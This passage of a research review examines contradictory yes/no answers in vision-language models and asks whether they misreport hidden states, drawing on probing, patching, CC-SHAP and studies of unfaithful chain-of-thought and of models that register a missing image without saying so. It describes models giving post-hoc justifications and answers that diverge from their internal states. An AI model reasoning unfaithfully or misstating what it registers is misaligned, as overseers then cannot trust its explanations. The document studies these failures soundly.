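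It is less certain that this explains the loss of accuracy. Before any blocking, the two orders were almost equally accurate on these 250 questions, at 57.6% and 58.8%, so the sample barely shows that loss. The stronger evidence is that repeating the question improves accuracy. Prompt order can also cause or remove one kind of contradiction, answering yes to opposite questions. With the question first, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to everything, which would give it a contradiction rate of 100% on such questions. With the question last, its accuracy on POPE, a yes/no test about objects in pictures, rose from 50.0% to 87.1%.

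Another possible cause is how the model distributes its attention over the picture. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the same content in open questions and in yes/no questions. On one benchmark, the yes/no form reduced the share of attention on the relevant part of the picture from 19% to about 12%. The difference arose in roughly layers 12 to 22 of 28, where the model combines text and picture. They then increased the attention to match the open form. On questions about small details, yes/no accuracy rose by 2.7 points when they strengthened attention to the whole picture and by 2.0 points when they redirected it to the relevant part. On general questions, the gains were 0.2 and 1.3 points, respectively.

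These gains show that attention has a modest causal effect. Fan and colleagues call misplaced attention the principal cause of the errors, but to support that claim they would need to show that correcting it recovers most of the accuracy lost with the yes/no form. Since "same?" and "different?" are both yes/no questions, misplaced attention could make both answers less reliable without explaining why they conflict.

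The studies seem to disagree about whether models fail to encode visual information or fail to use it, but the answer can depend on which token a study probes. If the image tokens encode the bus's colour but the question's tokens attend to the wrong place, the colour is missing from the last token. A probe on the image tokens would then suggest a read-out failure, while a probe on the last token would suggest an encoding failure.

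The photograph pairs also require the model to compare two images, which the banana example doesn't. A model might encode a red bus in one picture and a green bus in the other without representing that the colours differ. Small alterations also make it more likely that the model simply fails to encode the change. In one of the hard pairs, the alteration removes a baseball player who fills about 0.5% of the photograph, while the banana's colour is obvious.

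### Accepting a statement and its opposite

*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) reports the experiment closest to yes/yes answers. Models judged whether a statement about a picture, such as "The red car is left of the blue truck", was true, and then judged the same statement with "left" changed to "right". LLaVA-1.5-7B changed its verdict in 1.2% of cases, which fits one change in 84. It also accepted 78% of a separate set of plainly false statements, so most of its repeated verdicts were probably "true" both times.

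Thube then patched states from runs in which LLaVA correctly rejected a false statement into runs in which it wrongly accepted one about the same picture. This changed the answer from "true" to "false" in about 23% of trials. Patching attention changed the answer more often than patching the feed-forward parts, the opposite of what we would expect if the feed-forward parts were the main source of the contradictions. Thube describes the layers with the strongest effects as "mid-to-late" but identifies them as layers 7 and 8. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so these are early ones unless the numbering covers only a selection of layers.

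The donor runs all ended in "false", so a patch may have passed on a tendency to reject statements instead of better information about the picture. Thube used random donors to control for the effect of inserting any foreign state, but this rules out a tendency to reject only if those donors also ended in "false". A direct check would apply the same patch while the model judges the true statement. If the model still accepts it, the patch has removed the contradiction, but if the model now rejects both statements, the patch has only replaced a bias toward "true" with a bias toward "false".

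## Do contradictory answers misreport what the model holds inside?

A false answer misreports the model's internal state only if the hidden states held the right one. Agreement with the hidden states is one of at least three things that researchers call faithfulness, and each needs its own test:

- *Agreement between answers.* The model's replies to "same?" and "different?" fit together. The contradiction rate measures this.
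- *Agreement between written reasoning and the process behind the answer.* If the model writes that the pictures differ because the bus is green in one of them, the bus's colour really is what led to the answer.
- *Agreement between an answer and the information in the hidden states.* If a probe can tell from the hidden states that the pictures differ, the model says that they differ.

A model's answers can be faithful to its hidden states without being consistent with each other, or the reverse. In the toy model of unreliable detection from the discussion of contradiction rates, a model detects the alteration in one run and misses it in the other. Its answers contradict each other, but each matches what the model detected in that run. Another model might detect the alteration in both runs and still answer that the pictures are the same and that they are not different. Those answers are consistent,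 but both misreport the hidden states.

### Tests that compare only outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many tests of explanations measure self-consistency and nothing more. They accept the usual definition, on which a faithful explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. But the tests never look at that process. They change the input and check whether the outputs still fit together:

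- Insert words that change the model's answer. The explanation fails if it doesn't mention them.
- Suggest an answer, as in "I think the answer is A". The explanation fails if the model adopts the suggestion without mentioning it.
- Insert a mistake into the model's written reasoning. The reasoning fails if the final answer stays the same.

A model could pass all of these tests even if separate computations produce its answer and its explanation, because training can make the two outputs consistent. It could also fail for other reasons, such as ignoring a mistake in the reasoning because it can answer correctly from the question alone.

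Parcalabescu and Frank ran several faithfulness tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, and the results differed widely between tests. In a later paper on vision-language models, *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?* (2025), they reported that results ranged from 0% to 100% faithful for the same models and data. Some disagreement is expected because different tests may check different requirements, but a range that wide means that no single score can be used as a measure of faithfulness in general.

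The objection applies directly to the contradiction rate and the consistency ratio, which compare only outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model could use the same parameters for two contradictory answers, so a contradiction doesn't prove that different mechanisms produced them.

Tests of this kind are still in use. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits a model's explanation to support a different answer, then gives it to the model in a new session along with the original question. If the model switches to the new answer, the test counts the original explanation as faithful. A model that always follows the explanation it is given would get a perfect score, even if its own explanations had nothing to do with its answers.

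Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure of whether the same parts of the input drive the answer and the explanation. It uses *Shapley values*, which divide the credit for an output among the input tokens. A token's share is the average change in the output's probability when the token is added to different subsets of the others. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.5 without the words "bus" and "green", 0.7 with "bus" alone, 0.5 with "green" alone and 0.9 with both. The share of "bus" is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3, and the share of "green" is (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1. The two shares add up to 0.4, the full rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

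CC-SHAP compares the shares for the answer with the shares for the explanation. It gives 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The comparison comes closer to the model's process than editing the input does, but it doesn't examine hidden states. Its inventors also call it a measure of self-consistency.

They later applied it to four vision-language models with 7 billion parameters each. Most were less self-consistent than text-only models, and in all four the picture contributed more to the explanation than to the answer. If that holds for the altered photographs, a model's description of the bus may draw on the pictures more than its yes-or-no answer does, even though the description is supposed to justify that answer.

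### When the argument changes with the question

Written reasoning makes a contradiction more informative, because the model states what supposedly led to each answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, a study first released in March 2025, had 15 leading models of the time reason step by step about reversed comparisons, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". The researchers built 4,834 pairs from facts about places, films, books and similar subjects, filtered out ambiguous ones, and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

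1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points from an even split.
3. The question with the lower accuracy was one where this leaning gives the wrong answer.

For opposite questions, the gap in accuracy equals |p + q − 1|, which is also the minimum contradiction rate. So if we match every response to one question with every response to the other, at least half of the combinations in a flagged pair are contradictory. A model that chose each answer at random would also contradict itself half the time, but it would be about equally accurate on both questions, so few of its pairs would be flagged. The rates below include only systematic contradictions and can't be compared with those for the photographs.

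| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04 |

The last figure is two pairs out of 4,834. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the researchers varied sampling randomness. The low rates are less certain. When the researchers collected 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified, so about a quarter had qualified by chance.

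In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, reasoning that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200.

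If the argument about hemispheres determined the first answer, something else must have determined the second, because the same argument gives yes to the reversed question. If the argument about continents determined the second answer and is the model's general standard, it should have appeared in the first answer too. The two arguments therefore can't both belong to one stable way of comparing places, and at least one of them isn't what generally determines the model's answers to such questions.

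However, each argument might still be a true account of its own run. The wording of the second question could have led the model to apply a different standard. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that different wordings bring up different facts from the training data. They consider after-the-fact justification more likely because the errors follow the leaning of the whole group of questions, and because probes can partly detect that leaning in the hidden states before the reasoning starts. On either account, the written reasoning is incomplete because it leaves out the influence of the wording, but it is false only if the stated argument played no part in the answer.

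They call their measure "behavioural faithfulness" and describe it as necessary but not sufficient for the internal computation to be faithful. Behavioural faithfulness may not be necessary if the wording can switch a model from one procedure it actually uses to another.

### Can hidden states expose unfaithful reasoning?

VERITAS, a method from October 2026, uses hidden states to detect unfaithful reasoning (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*). It starts with a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how a small change in each layer's hidden state affects the final layer on average, then applies the model's scoring step to the result. This gives the words that an intermediate state makes the model more likely to produce. Unlike the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers, the Jacobian lens approximates their average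 effect.

The researchers then took pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question and divided each text into five phases. For every layer and phase, they found the words that best match the difference between the two groups' hidden states. They trained a classifier on how strongly a new text's hidden states align with those words and how that alignment changes across layers and phases.

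The classifier averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy across five datasets with hidden states from Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with those from Llama 3.1 8B. The best alternatives scored 65.5% and 64.4%. Two small language models that judged only the visible text averaged about 58% and 50%, where 50% is chance.

But most of the hidden states don't come from the model that wrote the reasoning. Wang, He and colleagues fed finished texts, many of them written by models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the hidden states of these two models. The hidden states of a model reading a text may reflect that an argument looks evasive, but they can't contain the process another model used to reach its answer.

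The labels don't come from the hidden states of the models that wrote the texts either. In one dataset, every text follows a misleading hint and counts as faithful if it mentions relying on the hint. In the other four, experts judged the reasoning. VERITAS is therefore a promising detector of suspicious reasoning, but these tests don't compare a model's words with its own computation.

### Probes that outperform the answers

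Ding and Zhang compared answers with hidden states from the same run. They used CLadder, a benchmark of short stories with questions about cause and effect, and trained a linear probe on items that agree with common sense. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to 80 items where the story contradicts common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. The right answer is yes for 47.5% of these items. All figures in the table are percentages.

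| Model | Probe accuracy | Yes/no accuracy | Share answered yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 96.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.4 | 47.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.8 | 46.3 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.4 | 52.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.4 | 48.7 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 50.0 | 92.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.1 | 48.7 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 97.5 | 47.5 | 100 |

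Ding and Zhang interpret the low yes/no scores as a return to common sense. For several models, the last column suggests a simpler cause, a bias toward saying yes. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B said yes to everything, which gives exactly 47.5%, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B said yes to almost everything. If the hidden states contained the right answer, this bias would make the models' answers misreport it even without diverging representations.

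Whether the probe's accuracy shows that the hidden states contained the right answer depends on what the probe had learned. Probes at two layers fixed in advance were still at least 91.9% accurate, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the result. The logit lens had a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 58% at the layers examined, which indicates that the model had not yet formed its answer there.

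To check whether the probe had memorised topics, Ding and Zhang trained it on random labels, giving each question and its reverse the same label. It scored 64% to 69%, above chance because some topics appeared in both training and test, but well below the real probe. This control can't rule out the possibility that the probe relies on the question's format. Distinguishing a question from its reverse doesn't help in the control, where both have the same label, but it might help a great deal in the real task, where Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the right label partly coincides with the format.

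The paper therefore relies on a stricter test, with six groups of stories that separate a direct cause from a shared cause or a correlation. In both Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, the probe and the model's own answers were right on every item. This is better evidence that the hidden states encode the causal relation, but it shows no misreport, because the answers matched the hidden states.

The probe's direction also depends on wording. Ding and Zhang phrased the questions in five ways and trained a separate probe for each. Every probe was at least 95% accurate on its own phrasing, but accuracy on the other phrasings averaged 67% and was at chance for some combinations. A probe trained on "same?" might likewise fail on "different?", even if the hidden states held the same information about the photographs for both questions.

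The most convincing sign of a misreport comes from the model's answers rather than from a probe. In another test with stories that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one reversed. It chose correctly 98.8% of the time, but answered only 26.3% of ordinary yes/no questions about the same stories correctly. The correct arrow was apparently always option A, but the model doesn't simply prefer A, because accuracy stayed below 40% in a different version where A meant "Yes, this causes that" and was again always right. Swapping the two arrows would be a better check. If the result holds, the model can use the information in the story, and the yes/no format interferes.

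### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Ding and Zhang tried three interventions on Qwen2.5-7B, all at the last layer. In the first, they compared the hidden states for each question and its reverse, found the main direction in which the states differed, and erased it. They then measured how much the model's next-word probabilities still differed between the two questions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions).

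Over 30 pairs, this difference fell by 96.3%. Erasing a sham direction, derived in the same way from stories with nonsense words, reduced it by 31.7%, and erasing a random direction had no clear effect. The original direction therefore affects the output. But the outputs follow directly from the last layer's states, so removing the main difference between those states will tend to make the outputs alike. The probe was most accurate in this model at layer 8, and the experiment doesn't show that the information the probe found there reaches the output.

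The second intervention pushed the state along the same direction to see whether the answer would change. Accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, even when the push went two standard deviations beyond the average for common-sense items. With 80 items, the uncertainty is about 11 points either way, so a modest effect is still possible.

The third was activation patching. For 42 items that the model got wrong, Ding and Zhang replaced the last token's state with the state from a donor, a common-sense item that the model had answered correctly, usually one with the same causal structure. Accuracy rose from 0 to 57.1%, compared with 31.0% for random donors and 19.0% for adding only the average difference between donor and recipient states.

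A last-layer patch passes on the donor's answer, so the 57.1% means that 24 of the 42 donors gave the word that happened to be right for the recipient. It isn't evidence that the patch let the model give an answer it already held.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A model may never use the information that a successful probe finds. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, also warn that a failed probe doesn't prove that the model ignores the property. For example, when Ding and Zhang left two groups of stories out of the training data, the probe's accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model's own answers were all correct.

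The probe also learns from labelled examples, which the model doesn't get when it answers a question. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues trained the language model GPT2-XL itself on correct question-and-answer pairs. Its answers beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on factual claims, but the probe was still 1.7 points better on general yes/no questions. Part of a probe's advantage can therefore come from this extra training.

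Probe results are harder to interpret when the question compares two photographs. Suppose a hidden state holds two numbers, one for the bus's colour in each picture, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The colours differ for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and match for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates these two groups, so a linear probe fails unless the model has already made the comparison. A probe with an extra layer can make the comparison itself, so its success would show that both colours are present, but not that the model ever represented them as different.

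### Does the model hold one view and misstate it?

One way to read a yes/yes pair is that the model holds a single, correct view of the photographs and misstates it when asked whether they are the same. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, looked for a similar split between what vision-language models register and what they say. They asked nine models 1,000 questions each, once with the picture and once with a black rectangle in its place, and looked for cases that met three conditions:

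- With the black rectangle, statements such as "The image is completely black" became much more likely, by a factor of at least 4.5 per token.
- The probabilities of the words in the answer changed substantially.
- The model still gave a definite answer to the question about the missing picture.

Of the 9,000 cases, 28.1% met all three conditions. An earlier version of the paper reported 75.9%, but its test wrongly included many replies in which the model had pointed out that the image was black. The share ranged from 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 71.8% for Pixtral-12B, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 25.5%. Two people independently read a sample of the replies. In 20 of the 25 qualifying cases on which they agreed, the reply gave no sign that anything was wrong with the image.

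A vision-language model can register something important about its input without mentioning it. Hong and Quan trained linear probes that told blank pictures from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model, and they conclude only that the hidden states register the missing picture. A blank picture contains no correct answer, so these cases can't show that a model holds the right answer and states a wrong one. Hong and Quan also cite work by Zhang in which probes recovered the right answer in many of a model's errors, but patching the hidden states had no causal effect.

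### Do the probe and the answer draw on different information?

A probe and an answer can also disagree because they rely on different information. Liu and colleagues found that probes of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early text models, were more accurate than the models' answers on three sets of questions, though sometimes only slightly. For GPT-J, probe accuracy was 62.5% against 61.8% for answers on general yes/no questions, 88.6% against 84.1% on science questions, and 71.0% against 50.4% on factual claims.

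Liu and colleagues then separated the disagreements by confidence. If a model represents the truth internally but states something else, the probe should be confidently right when the model's answer is confidently wrong. They found a significant number of such cases only for the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. Most disagreements involved uncertainty, often with the model confidently wrong and the probe unsure. On other questions, the model was confidently right while the probe was unsure.

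Liu and colleagues also combined the probe's probabilities with those from the model's answers. In four of six tests, the combination was more accurate than the probe alone. For GPT-J on science questions, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. If the answers were just a degraded version of what the probe reads, adding them should have helped little. The paper concludes that most mismatches come from different prediction pathways, not from an intent to produce false output. The models tested are far weaker than current ones, and each dataset had only one prompt format, but the same analysis would work on the photographs.

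### Is there a single view to report?

Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that contradictory answers should be compared with one underlying opinion. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* summarises his remarks in MIT Technology Review. Anthropic found that its model Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected mechanism to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. Batson compares a model to a book in which pizza is the best food on page 5 and pasta is the best food on page 17, so that it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks.

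How separate these mechanisms are seems to depend on the model. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identifies the components that three judging tasks share, then measures how much checking factual claims relies on them. Gemma-3-12B relied on them far more than Qwen2.5-7B did. The finding about Claude's knowledge of bananas may therefore not apply to another model, or to a comparison of two photographs.

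The book analogy also doesn't fit the photographs perfectly. When the photographs come first in the prompt, both answers start from the same image-token states, so separate views can form only in the tokens of the question and the reply.

### What each reading predicts

Suppose researchers train a probe on the last token of the prompt to tell whether the two pictures differ. They would have to add identical pairs to the training data, since the two pictures differ in every SPD-Faith Bench pair. The readings imply different probe results for a yes/yes pair. The table also includes the simplest alternative, that the hidden states never encoded the alteration.

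| Reading | What the probe finds in the two runs | Does the answer to "same?" misreport the hidden states? |
|---|---|---|
| One view, misstated | "They differ", with high confidence, both times | Yes |
| Different information | Often unsure, and sometimes wrong when the answer is right | Unclear, because the probe isn't a reliable record of what the answer draws on |
| No single view | "The same" in the "same?" run, and "they differ" in the other | No |
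| Alteration never encoded | No better than chance in either run | No |

The probe has to work for both questions. Otherwise, its failure to transfer between wordings could be mistaken for two separate views in the model. Training the probe on runs from both questions would reduce that risk, provided that it can't get the right label from the wording alone.

Lv and colleagues claim that the model switches between two ways of processing the photographs. Of these readings, the closest to their claim is that the model has no single view of the photographs. If the model holds one view and misstates it, its hidden states agree about the photographs in both runs, and the divergence must lie in something else. If it forms a different view under each question, the divergence could well produce the contradiction. But each answer would then match the hidden states behind it, so the contradiction would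 be an inconsistency, not a misreport.
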